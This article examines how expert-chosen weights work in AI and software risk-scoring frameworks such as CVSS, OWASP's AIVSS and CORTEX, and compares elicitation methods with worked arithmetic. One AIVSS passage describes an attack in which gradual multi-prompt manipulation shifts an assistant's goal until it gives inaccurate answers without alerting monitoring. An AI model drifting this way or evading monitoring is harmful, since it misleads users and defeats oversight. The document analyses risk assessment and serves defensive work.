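# Validating expert-set weights in AI risk assessment frameworks

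## Risk scores and the weights inside them

An AI risk framework is a method for identifying the ways an AI system could cause harm and judging how serious each one is. Frameworks divide risk into categories of harm or threat, such as data leakage or misuse, and assessors rate a system on each category. Some frameworks also combine the ratings into a composite score, a single number for a whole system or for one flaw in it. Combining them requires weights, the numbers that set how much each category's rating counts in the total. Weights are expert-set when people choose them by judgment rather than estimating them from records of actual harm.

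### Why organisations want one number

Two of the best-known frameworks produce no score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that organizes the work into four functions (govern, map, measure, manage), and the European Union's AI Act sorts applications into broad tiers such as "high risk" and "limited risk". Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) complained in *CORTEX* that without a score, engineers are left guessing whether a chatbot that invents facts is more dangerous than a recommender system whose accuracy drifts as its data change. They added that a risk assessment without numbers is hard to fit into a formal audit.

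People working in software security wanted such scores earlier because they had so many bugs to deal with. *Common Weakness Scoring System (CWSS)* (2014), from the US research organisation MITRE, describes developers who face hundreds or thousands of bug reports and must choose which to fix first, often with incomplete information. A score lets them rank the reports. There is still demand for such scores. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, had proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards.

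The Forum's proposal follows the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which AI frameworks have repeatedly borrowed from. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a software flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and how badly it would damage the confidentiality of data, and gets a severity score from 0 to 10. The NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, labels scores up to 3.9 "Low", 4.0 to 6.9 "Medium", 7.0 to 8.9 "High", and 9.0 and above "Critical".

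Version 4.0 of CVSS has no list of coefficients to inspect. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers sorted 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups, then ranked the groups by severity using experts' comparisons of examples from them. Experts also chose where to divide the ranking into Low, Medium and the other severity levels. The scores are stored in a lookup table, as the security centre CERT/CC explains in *CVSS v4*. The weights are therefore implicit in the experts' ranking of the 270 groups. NIST (2022) similarly described the previous version, which used an equation, as resting on human expert opinion.

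### The weighted sum

The plainest way to get from several scores to one is to multiply each by its weight and add up the results:

R = w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + wₙ·sₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Each s is the score on one category, each w is that category's weight, and R is the composite score. Because the weights add to 1, R stays on the same scale as the category scores. If a category has a weight of 0.5, one extra point on it raises R by half a point, whatever the other scores are.

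A framework might have three categories, weighted by a panel of experts: misuse (0.5), data leakage (0.3) and system failure (0.2). Assessors score two systems from 0 to 10, where higher is worse.

| Category | Weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Data leakage | 0.3 | 2 | 7 |
| System failure | 0.2 | 3 | 6 |
| Composite score | | 5.2 | 5.3 |

System A's total is 4.0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 5.2, and system B's is 2.0 + 2.1 + 1.2 = 5.3, so B is rated slightly riskier. B scores four points lower than A on misuse, which lowers its total by 2.0 relative to A's. It scores five points higher on leakage and three higher on failure, which adds 1.5 and 0.6. The weights determine the size of these amounts, which nearly cancel and leave a gap of 0.1. An organisation that deals with the higher score first would start with B, and that decision would depend as much on the panel's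 three weights as on the systems themselves.

### Weights that do not look like weights

Coefficients in a formula are the easy case, because a critic can point at them. Other weights are harder to spot.

Some weights are set in the step that turns words into numbers. In CWSS, MITRE gave a technical impact of "Critical" the value 1.0, "High" 0.9, "Medium" 0.6 and "Low" 0.3. A move from Medium to High therefore counts three times as much as a move from High to Critical. "Unknown" gets 0.5 on every factor, so missing information also affects the score. MITRE then multiplied three subscores together, one running from 0 to 100 and two from 0 to 1. A value near zero on either of the 0-to-1 subscores brings the total close to zero, however bad the rest of the assessment looks, which no single term in a weighted sum can do.

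Caps and floors have a similar effect. Suppose the panel in the example adds a floor, so that any system scoring 8 or more on some category gets a total of at least 7. System A then rises from 5.2 to 7 and passes system B, although the coefficients haven't changed. A cap lowers totals instead. If the panel ruled that a certified system could never total more than 5, certification would override any scores that would otherwise push the total higher.

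The choice of categories also affects the weights. A harm that the panel leaves off the list has a weight of zero, and splitting a category can increase its weight without the panel realizing it. For example, if data leakage is one of three equally weighted categories, it has a weight of one third. If the panel splits it into leaks of training data and leaks of user data, and weights all four categories equally, leakage then has half the total weight.

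Equal weights need a defence just as unequal weights like 0.5 and 0.2 do, because a panel that gives each category one third has decided that a point of misuse matters as much as a point of system failure.

### Ten equal factors in AIVSS

The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a framework from 2026, contains nearly all of these. It comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer community that publishes widely used lists of software flaws. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on March 19 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS scores flaws in AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals over many steps and act through software tools. OWASP assumes that an agent's abilities make ordinary flaws worse. For example, a flaw that exposes a database is serious in a passive reporting tool, but far worse in an agent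 that can read the database, interpret it and email the contents to a competitor.

An assessor begins with the flaw's CVSS score and then rates the agent on ten factors:

- how freely it acts without human approval
- the reach of its tools
- how far natural language controls it
- its use of context
- the variability of its behaviour
- its opacity
- its memory across sessions
- its ability to change identity
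- its dealings with other agents
- its ability to modify itself

Each factor gets 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if full, and the assessor adds them up. Two formulas follow:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 when attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 when a working demonstration exists and 0.50 when the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional.

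In one of OWASP's worked cases, an attacker uses a long series of prompts to gradually shift an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers without alerting the monitoring. The CVSS score is 2.1 (Low). OWASP rates six factors at 1 (language, context, variability, opacity, memory and self-modification), autonomy at 0.5, and the other three at 0, for a sum of 6.5. The calculation uses the default threat multiplier of 0.97 and assumes no useful mitigation.

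1. The room left above the CVSS score is 10 − 2.1 = 7.9.
2. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98.
3. The total is 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1.

The flaw's rating has risen from Low to High. In such cases, OWASP advises constraining the agent first, because patching the flaw alone would change little. OWASP also recommends that a company committee use the scores, along with its own judgment, to class each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk. The class determines how much review and testing the agent gets before release.

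The equal weight given to the ten factors is the first to question, because OWASP does not consider them equally important. It publishes a matrix of the factors with the highest impact on each type of risk, but the score does not use it. For goal manipulation, the matrix lists language, autonomy, variability and context. Those four supplied 3.5 of the 6.5 points in the worked case, and opacity, memory and self-modification supplied the other 3.0 at the same rate.

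A factor's influence also depends on the starting CVSS score. When CVSS is 2.1, raising one factor from 0 to 1 adds about 0.77 to the total. In OWASP's tool-misuse case, where CVSS is 9.4, the same change adds about 0.06, roughly a thirteenth as much. If p is the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier, the score before mitigation is (1 − p) × CVSS + p × 10, a weighted average of the CVSS score and the maximum score. In the worked case p is 0.63, so the CVSS score, which measures the flaw's technical severity, has a weight of only 0.37.

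The mitigation factor caps the score. The sum in brackets can never exceed 10, so a flaw behind strong safeguards can never score above 6.7, which is Medium, even if it has the highest possible CVSS score and attackers are exploiting it now. The total can therefore fall below the CVSS score, which OWASP intends as a floor. OWASP's supply-chain case starts from a CVSS score of 9.3 and ends at 9.7, but with strong mitigation it would end at 6.5. Strong safeguards may well justify a reduction that large, but its size is still a judgment, and it can outweigh all ten factors.

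### Explicit weights in CORTEX

CORTEX, short for Composite Overlay for Risk Tiering and Exposure, is much easier to read. Muhammad and colleagues sorted AI failures into 29 groups and scored each group from 0 to 1 with an ordinary weighted sum:

score = 0.35·U + 0.15·C + 0.15·G + 0.10·T + 0.10·E + 0.15·R

U is the severity of the failure, calculated by multiplying likelihood by impact, rescaling the product to run from 0 to 1, and passing it through the curve 1 − e^(−3x), which rises steeply at first and then flattens. The other five terms mostly describe the system and its surroundings: the social sensitivity of its use (C), the regulatory oversight that applies to it (G), its technical exposure (T), its exposure through deployment, such as public access (E), and the risk that remains after safeguards (R).

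The paper explains its default weights in a few sentences. It describes them as a balanced profile for general-purpose systems that face the public but are not safety-critical. Severity gets 0.35 so that it remains the "most dominant factor". Governance and residual risk get "significant weight" to account for regulatory scrutiny and control failures, and the other three terms help distinguish one field of use from another. Organisations may set their own weights, and the paper leaves versions for healthcare and other fields to future work.

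This justification supports an ordering with severity first, but it doesn't support choosing 0.35 over 0.30 or 0.50. It also doesn't explain the whole ordering, because it groups context with technical and environmental exposure, but context has a weight of 0.15 and the other two have 0.10.

The word "dominant" also needs some care, because the five other terms together hold 0.65 of the weight. In the main example, a public chat assistant, those five terms take the same values for all 29 groups and add 0.4375 to every score. "Feedback loop abuse" therefore scores 0.438 with a likelihood of zero, while "discriminatory outcomes", at the top of both scales, scores only 0.770. With these weights and fixed values, no failure of this assistant can score in the "Minimal" tier (below 0.30) or the "Critical" tier (0.85 and above), although no written rule excludes those tiers.

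### Threat taxonomies and incident databases

Framework authors who want a basis outside their own judgment can use threat taxonomies, which are published classifications of threats or risks. MITRE ATLAS, for example, catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems and includes case studies. OWASP's Top 10 lists also rank their entries. OWASP (2025) credited hundreds of experts with shaping its list for AI agents, and OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list for large language model applications in September. Constantin (2026) reported in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power to act than it needs, rose from sixth place to third in that edition. Many such sources exist, and OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four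 lists to 25 frameworks.

The AI Incident Database holds more than 1,200 past events, from discriminatory algorithms to automation failures, each with a narrative and details such as the sector involved. The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies harms by severity. Muhammad and colleagues used both to rank their 29 groups by how often each type of incident appeared, and set likelihood from the ranks. The incident records therefore shaped the scores that go into the CORTEX formula, but the researchers supplied the weights themselves.

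If someone challenged the 0.5 weight on misuse in the example of systems A and B, the panel could reply that all its members agreed on the weight, that misuse ranks high on a respected list of threats, that another framework also weights it heavily, or that incident databases contain many cases of it. All of these replies could be true even if the right weight were 0.3.

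## What a weight claims about the world or about values

Whether the panel in the example should have given misuse a weight of 0.5 or 0.3 depends on what the weight means, which the panel hasn't said. Choo, Schoner and Wedley (1999), in *Interpretation of criteria weights in multicriteria decision making*, complained that many decision makers and researchers neglect what weights mean. The meaning depends on the rule for combining scores, and even in a plain weighted sum, a weight has several plausible interpretations. A weight of 0.5 for misuse could be read as a prediction about harm, a trade-off between harms, or a policy for dividing up attention.

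### Prediction, trade-off or policy

As a prediction, a weight of 0.5 for misuse means that misuse will account for half of the expected harm from a system with equal scores in all three categories. The condition of equal scores is needed because each category contributes its weight times its score. Misuse contributes 4.0 of system A's 5.2 points and 2.0 of system B's 5.3. Records of harm could prove such a prediction wrong. If an insurer followed several hundred systems with equal scores and found that misuse caused a fifth of the losses, then even a panel that had deliberated carefully would have been mistaken.

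A trade-off is a claim about what people would accept. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines it as how much one objective must gain to make up for doing less well on another. If a panel gives misuse a weight of 0.5 and data leakage a weight of 0.3, the weights imply that it would accept five extra points of data leakage to remove three points of misuse, since both are worth 1.5 points of the total. Loss records can't refute this directly. The weights are wrong if the panel clearly prefers one of two real systems that differ by exactly that swap, or if it is deciding on behalf of customers or patients who would refuse the swap.

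If a weight is a policy, a weight of 0.5 on misuse might mean spending half of the testing hours on it. This could be a bad policy even if misuse causes half of the harm, because testers may have no good way to reduce that harm. A smaller harm that is easier to fix could deserve more of their time. A policy weight is wrong when moving hours elsewhere would prevent more harm.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) treat weights almost purely as policy. An assessor scores each security control from 0 to 3 using evidence such as build logs and vulnerability scans. Fixed rules then convert these scores into a feasibility level from 0 to 3 for each MITRE ATLAS attack technique. The researchers state that these levels are not probabilities or forecasts. They put all the judgment calls, such as which controls count against which technique,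 into a versioned "policy object" that auditors can inspect. They also prove that the rules always return a level within the permitted range, and that strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible. No proof about the rules can show whether the policy directs attention to the right techniques.

### Probability times loss

Many weights are part prediction and part trade-off. A short derivation shows how the two combine.

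Suppose each category covers one kind of harmful event. The expected loss over a year is the probability of each event times the loss it would cause, added up:

E = p₁·L₁ + p₂·L₂ + … + pₙ·Lₙ

Suppose also that each score runs from 0 to 10 and is proportional to the probability of the event. If Pᵢ is the probability at a score of 10, then pᵢ = Pᵢ·sᵢ ÷ 10, and

E = (P₁L₁·s₁ + P₂L₂·s₂ + … + PₙLₙ·sₙ) ÷ 10

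This is a weighted sum of the scores. To make the weights add to 1, divide each product by the total of all the products:

wᵢ = PᵢLᵢ ÷ (P₁L₁ + P₂L₂ + … + PₙLₙ)

Each weight is therefore proportional to the probability at the top of the scale times the loss. The panel could have reached its weights like this:

| Category | Yearly probability at a score of 10 | Loss if it happens | Product | Weight |
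|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.02 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Data leakage | 0.20 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| System failure | 0.40 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The probabilities are empirical. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, says that probability is ultimately rooted in counting, because half of the events that a well-calibrated assessor rates at 50% will happen. Value is rooted in preferring one thing to another. Estimating the losses in the table takes both counting and preference. An accountant can work out what it costs to notify customers after a leak, but deciding how many leaks are as bad as one attack planned with a model's help is a matter of preference.

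*Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) uses separate models for the likelihood of each consequence and for how desirable people find it. A single weight combines the two. Suppose the panel learns that misuse at the top of the scale has a yearly probability of 0.01, not 0.02. The weight on misuse falls to 0.33, the weights on leakage and failure rise to 0.40 and 0.27, and system B now leads system A by 5.7 to 4.3. The weights would be the same if the panel had kept the probability at 0.02 but come to think misuse half as bad, so the weights alone don't show whether the panel corrected its probability estimate or changed its values.

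For the same reason, experts can agree on a weight while disagreeing about the risk. One expert may think misuse has a probability of 0.02 and a loss of 50, while another may think it has a probability of 0.10 and a loss of 10. If they agree about the other categories, both give misuse a weight of 0.5, although their estimates of its probability and loss each differ by a factor of five.

The derivation also requires the loss figures to measure how bad an outcome is, which isn't always the same as the amount of damage. Keeney compares a project that will certainly kill half the fish in a stream with one that has an even chance of killing all or none. The expected number of dead fish is the same, but Keeney says most people would prefer the certain loss of half. A panel that used counts of dead fish or leaked records as its losses would miss such preferences.

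### Why a weight needs a range

A weight depends on where its scale ends, because it includes the probability and the loss at the top of the scale. If two categories each have an expected loss of 10 units at a score of 10, the right weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If the panel then redefines the second scale so that a score of 10 stands for an expected loss of 100 units, the right weights become 10 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.09 and 100 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.91, even though nobody on the panel has changed their mind about any harm.

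Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, give the general rule. Multiply each old weight by the factor T by which its range has grown, then divide by the new total:

wᵢ′ = Tᵢwᵢ ÷ (T₁w₁ + T₂w₂ + … + Tₙwₙ)

Stretching a scale without adjusting the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose a panel doubles the loss covered by the leakage scale, which halves every leakage score. System A's leakage score drops from 2 to 1 and system B's from 7 to 3.5. With the old weights, A totals 4.9 and B 4.25, so A overtakes B. If the panel also doubles the leakage weight and rescales the weights, the totals are 4.00 and 4.08, and B stays just ahead. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns users of weighted averages about this dependence on scoring scales.

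Morton compares weights to exchange rates between currencies, and calls it meaningless to ask how important one criterion is relative to another. The question "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" has no answer until it specifies amounts, for example by asking how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives. In CORTEX's chat assistant example, the five terms other than severity never vary, so their combined weight of 0.65 has no effect on the ranking.

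People find it hard to take ranges into account even when told to. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked 24 undergraduates to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for liquefied gas plants, then changed the range of one attribute. In the gas problem, the worst environmental damage was $16 million in one version and $12 million in the other. The instructions said to consider ranges, but the 20 students who followed the procedure didn't adjust their weights appropriately. In a second experiment with only two attributes, the researchers doubled one range and asked directly whether the weights should change, and most people said no.

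The researchers suspected that people kept using plausible ranges they already had in mind. If so, an expert's weights could fit the range the expert imagines but not the one in the framework. Later experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) tested different ways of asking for weights. Direct ratings of importance didn't change with the range at all. Weights adjusted more when people valued a move from the bottom of a scale to the top or made explicit trade-offs, but still less than they should have.

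### When a low score can make up for a high one

Adding scores lets a low score in one category compensate for a high one in another. With the panel's weights, a system that scores 10 on misuse and 0 on everything else gets the same total, 5.0, as a system that scores 5 on everything. If the panel would release the second system but never the first, it doesn't accept the trade-offs in its own formula.

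If the composite score estimates expected loss, the offsetting is arithmetic, because expected losses add up wherever they come from. This requires only that the loss from two events together equal the sum of their separate losses. Under the trade-off reading, adding requires a stronger assumption about people's preferences. Decision analysts have worked out when that assumption holds, notably Raiffa and Keeney (1975) in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. One standard condition is that the trade-off between two categories does not depend on the levels of the others. The panel could test this by asking whether it would still swap three points of misuse for five of leakage in a system that already fails every day. Morton and Fasolo write in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA* that an additive formula "disallows interactions in value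 between criteria".

AI risks interact. OWASP says its most common agent risks "often overlap or reinforce each other". For example, powerful tools are probably much more dangerous when nobody checks how the agent uses them. But the AIVSS factor sum rises by the same one point when an agent goes from no external tools to powerful ones, whether or not a human has to approve every action.

Multiplying is sometimes better than adding. Morton's example is the quality-adjusted life year, which measures health benefit by multiplying length of life by its quality. Adding the two would give value to a life extension of zero length, as long as the patient would have been healthy during it. CORTEX has the same problem, which is why "feedback loop abuse" could score 0.438 with a likelihood of zero. If the formula multiplied severity by context, a failure that can't happen would score zero.

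### Ranks and distances

A weighted sum also needs scores on an interval scale, where equal steps stand for equal differences, so a move from 2 to 3 matters as much as a move from 8 to 9. An ordinal scale, such as minor, moderate and severe, gives only an order.

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are "not interval data". The step from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't represent the same difference in real-world impact as the step from 9.0 to 10.0, so users should never average scores across findings. They should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical, but act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 because it crosses from Medium to High.

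The same warning applies to the inputs. Adding up the ten factor ratings assumes that going from "none" (0) to "partial" (0.5) matters as much as going from "partial" to "full" (1). For autonomy, OWASP defines "partial" as acting alone only in non-critical or sandboxed settings, and "full" as acting alone in production or critical systems. The second step looks much larger. If "partial" counted for 0.3, the order of the three levels would stay the same, but the goal-manipulation case described earlier would have a factor sum of 6.3 instead of 6.5. Its score would fall from 7.1 to 6.9 and its rating from High to Medium, a difference that OWASP advises users to act on.

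Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, tried to avoid relying on distances between levels of severity. They point out that annotators may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than inconvenience, but disagree about how much worse. They used 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository, which record the kind of harm and who suffered it. They ranked nine affected groups, such as users, workers and vulnerable groups, by the severity of the harm AI could do them. For each category of harm, they then plotted the cumulative share of incidents against the rank of the group affected and took the area under the curve. Political and physical harms scored highest.

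They say the result depends only on the order of the severity levels, but the formula doesn't bear this out. With M groups ranked from 1 (least severe) to M, the area works out as

AIH = (average rank − ½) ÷ M

Averaging ranks treats them as evenly spaced. Suppose all the incidents in one category affect the group ranked fifth of nine, while another category's incidents are split equally between the groups ranked first and ninth. Both categories have an average rank of 5 and a score of 0.5. Whether the second category is worse depends on whether the gap between ranks 5 and 9 is larger than the gap between ranks 1 and 5, which the ranking alone doesn't show. Vei and colleagues found their results were stable when they changed the order of the groups, but each of those orders still had evenly spaced ranks.

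The method also still requires someone to make a large value judgment about whose harm is the most severe. Because it assigns severity to the affected group rather than to each incident, a trivial incident and a grave one count the same if they affect the same people.

### Are weights only value judgments?

One could object that weights express values, so trying to validate them is a category mistake: incident data cannot establish how much privacy is worth, for example. Morton writes that when objectives conflict, "no right answer exists". Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, treat the weighing as openly value-laden. They propose judging risks under the EU's AI Act partly by weighing the fundamental values an AI system affects against how far the Act's restrictions interfere with those values. The test comes from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, who developed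 it for conflicts between constitutional principles.

The objection holds for part of the loss figure, but a weight also contains a probability. Novelli and colleagues themselves define the magnitude of a risk by both the likelihood of harm and its severity. Many frameworks also weight things that aren't harms in themselves, such as an agent's opacity or memory. These matter because of the harm they may lead to, so their weights depend on how often they lead to harm and how severe that harm is.

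People are bad at weighting indirect measures. In the experiments in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, subjects weighed the cost of pollution control against emissions, which served as an indirect measure of illness. Nearly all of them gave emissions too much weight by the standard of expected utility theory, and this error led to worse results in a simulated policy decision. They seem to have relied on a general feeling about how important each objective was. Their values don't justify these weights, because the weights served their own goals badly.

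For an insurer who cares only about payouts, weights are forecasts that better data will eventually settle, because every loss is already in the same currency. A regulator's weights also depend on how bad it judges each kind of harm to be. A complete record of the next ten years of AI incidents, with, say, 40 deaths, three million leaked medical files and 900 days of outages, would show how often each harm had occurred, but the regulator would still have to decide how many leaked files are as bad as a death. Putting a price on each harm would require the same decision. People also differ about such decisions. Keeney imagines one group that would sacrifice every fish in a stream for a 1,000-megawatt power plant and another that wouldn't give up one percent of them, and a more accurate count of the fish wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

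A panel that publishes its probabilities and losses separately, as in the table above, makes both easier to challenge. Incident data could show that the 0.02 probability for misuse is wrong, and the people who would suffer the harm could dispute the loss of 50.

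## How one expert's judgments become weights

A panel can also ask experts for the weights themselves instead of calculating them from probabilities and losses. Using a structured procedure to get such numbers from people is called elicitation. *Comparison of Key Weighting Methods in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Wolny, 2025) compares the main procedures. Those that rely on judgment are direct rating, swing weighting and its relatives, the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) and the best-worst method. Experts answer different questions in each one, so the same expert can end up with different weights even if their view of each risk hasn't changed.

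### Ratings, points and swings

In direct rating, the expert rates each category's importance with a number, and an analyst divides each rating by the total. Ratings of 100 for misuse, 60 for data leakage and 40 for system failure add up to 200, so the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In point allocation, the expert divides a fixed budget, often 100 points, among the categories. In SMART (Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique), the expert gives the least important category 10 points and works up to the most important. Giving 10 points to system failure, 15 to data leakage and 25 to misuse would produce the same weights as the direct ratings above.

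An expert can answer all of these questions without knowing what a score of 10 stands for. Someone who rates misuse at 100 might be thinking of its likelihood, its potential severity or how much attention it deserves. Point allocation comes closest to the policy reading of a weight, because dividing 100 points is much like dividing 100 hours of testing.

Swing weighting builds the range into the question:

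1. The expert imagines a system that scores 10, the worst possible score, in every category.
2. The expert picks the category they would most like to bring down from 10 to 0, and gives that improvement 100 points.
3. The expert picks the next most valuable improvement and rates it relative to the first, and continues until every category has points.
4. The analyst divides each category's points by the total.

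In the previous section's table, the expected yearly loss at a score of 10 was 1.0 for misuse, 0.6 for leakage and 0.4 for failure. An expert who accepted those figures would give 100, 60 and 40 points. Swing weighting fits the trade-off reading because the points compare removing one harm with removing another. It can also produce weights for expected loss if the expert knows the probability and size of the loss that a score of 10 represents in each category.

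In trade-off weighting, the expert adjusts one system's score until two systems are equally bad. Suppose one system scores 10 on leakage and 0 on misuse, and the other scores 0 on leakage. The expert says what misuse score would make the second system just as bad as the first. If the answer is 6, then 10 times the leakage weight equals 6 times the misuse weight, which is the same ratio as 0.3 to 0.5. This is the most direct way to ask about a swap, but people find it hard. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) tested it on people choosing between jobs, and 35 of 373 gave an answer that implied a weight of zero. For instance, some rated a job with the best salary and the worst career prospects no higher than a job with the worst of both.

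### Pairwise comparisons in AHP

Thomas Saaty developed AHP in the 1970s. The expert looks at two categories at a time and says which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. The odd numbers have verbal labels: 1 means equally important, 3 slightly more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely.

Suppose an expert says that misuse is twice as important as leakage, leakage twice as important as failure, and misuse four times as important as failure. The analyst puts these answers in a matrix. Each row compares one category with all three, and reverse comparisons are reciprocals, so the entry for leakage compared with misuse is 1/2.

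| | Misuse | Leakage | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Leakage | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Failure | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, scaled to add to 1. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. Here the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, or 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. Multiplying the first row by them gives

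1 × 0.571 + 2 × 0.286 + 4 × 0.143 ≈ 1.714 = 3 × 0.571

The other two rows also give three times their own category's weight, so the proportions stay the same.

The three answers agree, since two times two is four, so any two of them would have fixed the weights. The eigenvector is more useful when answers conflict. If the expert had called misuse six times as important as failure and kept the other two answers, no set of weights could match all three, and the eigenvector would give a compromise of 0.614, 0.268 and 0.117. AHP's consistency ratio measures how badly the answers conflict.

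The expert in the first example ranks the categories in the same order as the panel, which chose weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But with the expert's weights, system A scores 5.6 and system B scores 5.1, so A is now the riskier system.

An AHP weight is harder to interpret, because analysts usually ask experts to compare the importance of two criteria without giving the range of either scale. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, call the interpretation of AHP weights "less clear" than that of weights from value theory, the basis of swing and trade-off weighting. An analyst can fix this by asking about particular changes, such as "How many times worse is a misuse score of 10 than a leakage score of 10?" This is a question about a trade-off, whatever method the analyst then uses to process the answer.

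### The best-worst method

AHP needs a comparison for every pair of categories, or 3 comparisons for three categories and 45 for ten. The best-worst method, which Jafar Rezaei introduced in 2015, needs 17 for ten. The expert first names the most important category (the "best") and the least important (the "worst"). They then compare the best with each of the others, and each of the others with the worst, usually on the same 1 to 9 scale. The original version sets the weights so that the largest gap between any answer and the matching ratio of weights is as small as possible.

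With only three categories, the best-worst method needs the same three comparisons as AHP. Misuse is the best and failure the worst, and consistent answers again give weights of 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. If the expert again answers 2, 2 and 6, the largest gap between an answer and the corresponding ratio of weights can be no smaller than 0.37. The ratios become 2.37, 2.37 and 5.63, and the weights are 0.625, 0.264 and 0.111. These differ slightly from the 0.614, 0.268 and 0.117 that AHP gives for the same answers. The expert is still judging importance, so best-worst weights are as ambiguous as AHP weights unless the analyst states the ranges.

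### Rank reversal

AHP can also score the systems. The analyst compares them on each category and rescales their scores to add to 1 within that category, so each system's total depends on which other systems are compared.

System A scored 8, 2 and 3 in the three categories, and system B scored 4, 7 and 6. If the comparisons follow the ratios of those scores, A gets 8/12 of the misuse share and B gets 4/12. The table shows the effect by applying the weights 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143, first to A and B alone and then with an exact copy of B added.

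| | Misuse share | Leakage share | Failure share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with B only | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.492 |
| B, with A only | 0.333 | 0.778 | 0.667 | 0.508 |
| A, after adding the copy | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.350 |
| B, after adding the copy | 0.250 | 0.438 | 0.400 | 0.325 |

B starts out slightly riskier than A, but adding a copy of B makes A rank as riskier. Belton and Gear described this kind of rank reversal in 1983, and Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, traces it to the rescaling. The copy raises the sum of the misuse scores from 12 to 16 and the sum of the leakage scores from 9 to 16. Before the copy, a point of misuse counted as much as 1.5 points of leakage. Afterwards it counts as much as 2, although the expert's weights haven't changed.

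Defenders of AHP reply that people's preferences also depend on what else is on offer. A buyer who prefers a cheap car to a better one may switch after seeing a third car that costs far more than either but is barely better than the second. They argue that a method that models human choice should therefore allow reversals. Saaty introduced a variant of AHP in response to Belton and Gear, but researchers later found that replacing an option that wasn't the best with a worse one could still cause reversals.

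The reply is somewhat convincing for shopping but weak for risk assessment, because a second copy of system B on the list doesn't make system A any more dangerous to its users. A framework can avoid the problem by using AHP only for the category weights and scoring each system against fixed definitions.

### The same person, five methods

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment is a good test of how much the weighting method matters because each person used every method on the same problem. They recruited 407 people online, mostly students. Each subject named three jobs or careers they were considering, chose two to five attributes such as salary, and weighted them with five methods in random order. For AHP, each subject used either the standard 1 to 9 scale or a "balanced" one with smaller numbers. The table shows the average ratio of the top attribute's weight to the second attribute's. The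 ranges cover groups that used different versions of AHP.

| Method | First weight ÷ second weight |
|---|---|
| AHP, 1 to 9 scale | 3.76–3.93 |
| AHP, balanced scale | 2.17–2.44 |
| SMART | 1.46–1.83 |
| Direct rating | 1.31–1.62 |
| Trade-off | 1.36–1.56 |
| Swing | 1.23–1.45 |

With only two categories, a ratio of 3.8 would give weights of 0.79 and 0.21, and a ratio of 1.4 would give weights of 0.58 and 0.42.

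The results for the decisions themselves were better. All five methods put the same job first for 69% of the subjects, and ranked all three jobs in the same order for 56%. For the other 31%, the top choice depended on the method. The subjects were about equally satisfied with the final scores from every method, so an expert's approval of the result doesn't show that the weights are right.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen think the differences come mainly from the numbers each method leads people to use. In swing weighting, which starts at 100, 62% of subjects used only multiples of ten, compared with 44% in SMART, which starts at 10. Pöyhönen gives the example of someone with four attributes who answers 10, 20, 40 and 70 in SMART but 70, 80, 90 and 100 in swing weighting. The top attribute's weight is 0.50 in SMART and 0.29 in swing weighting. The two sets of answers agree only on the order of the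 attributes, which she suggests is often all that people mean to express.

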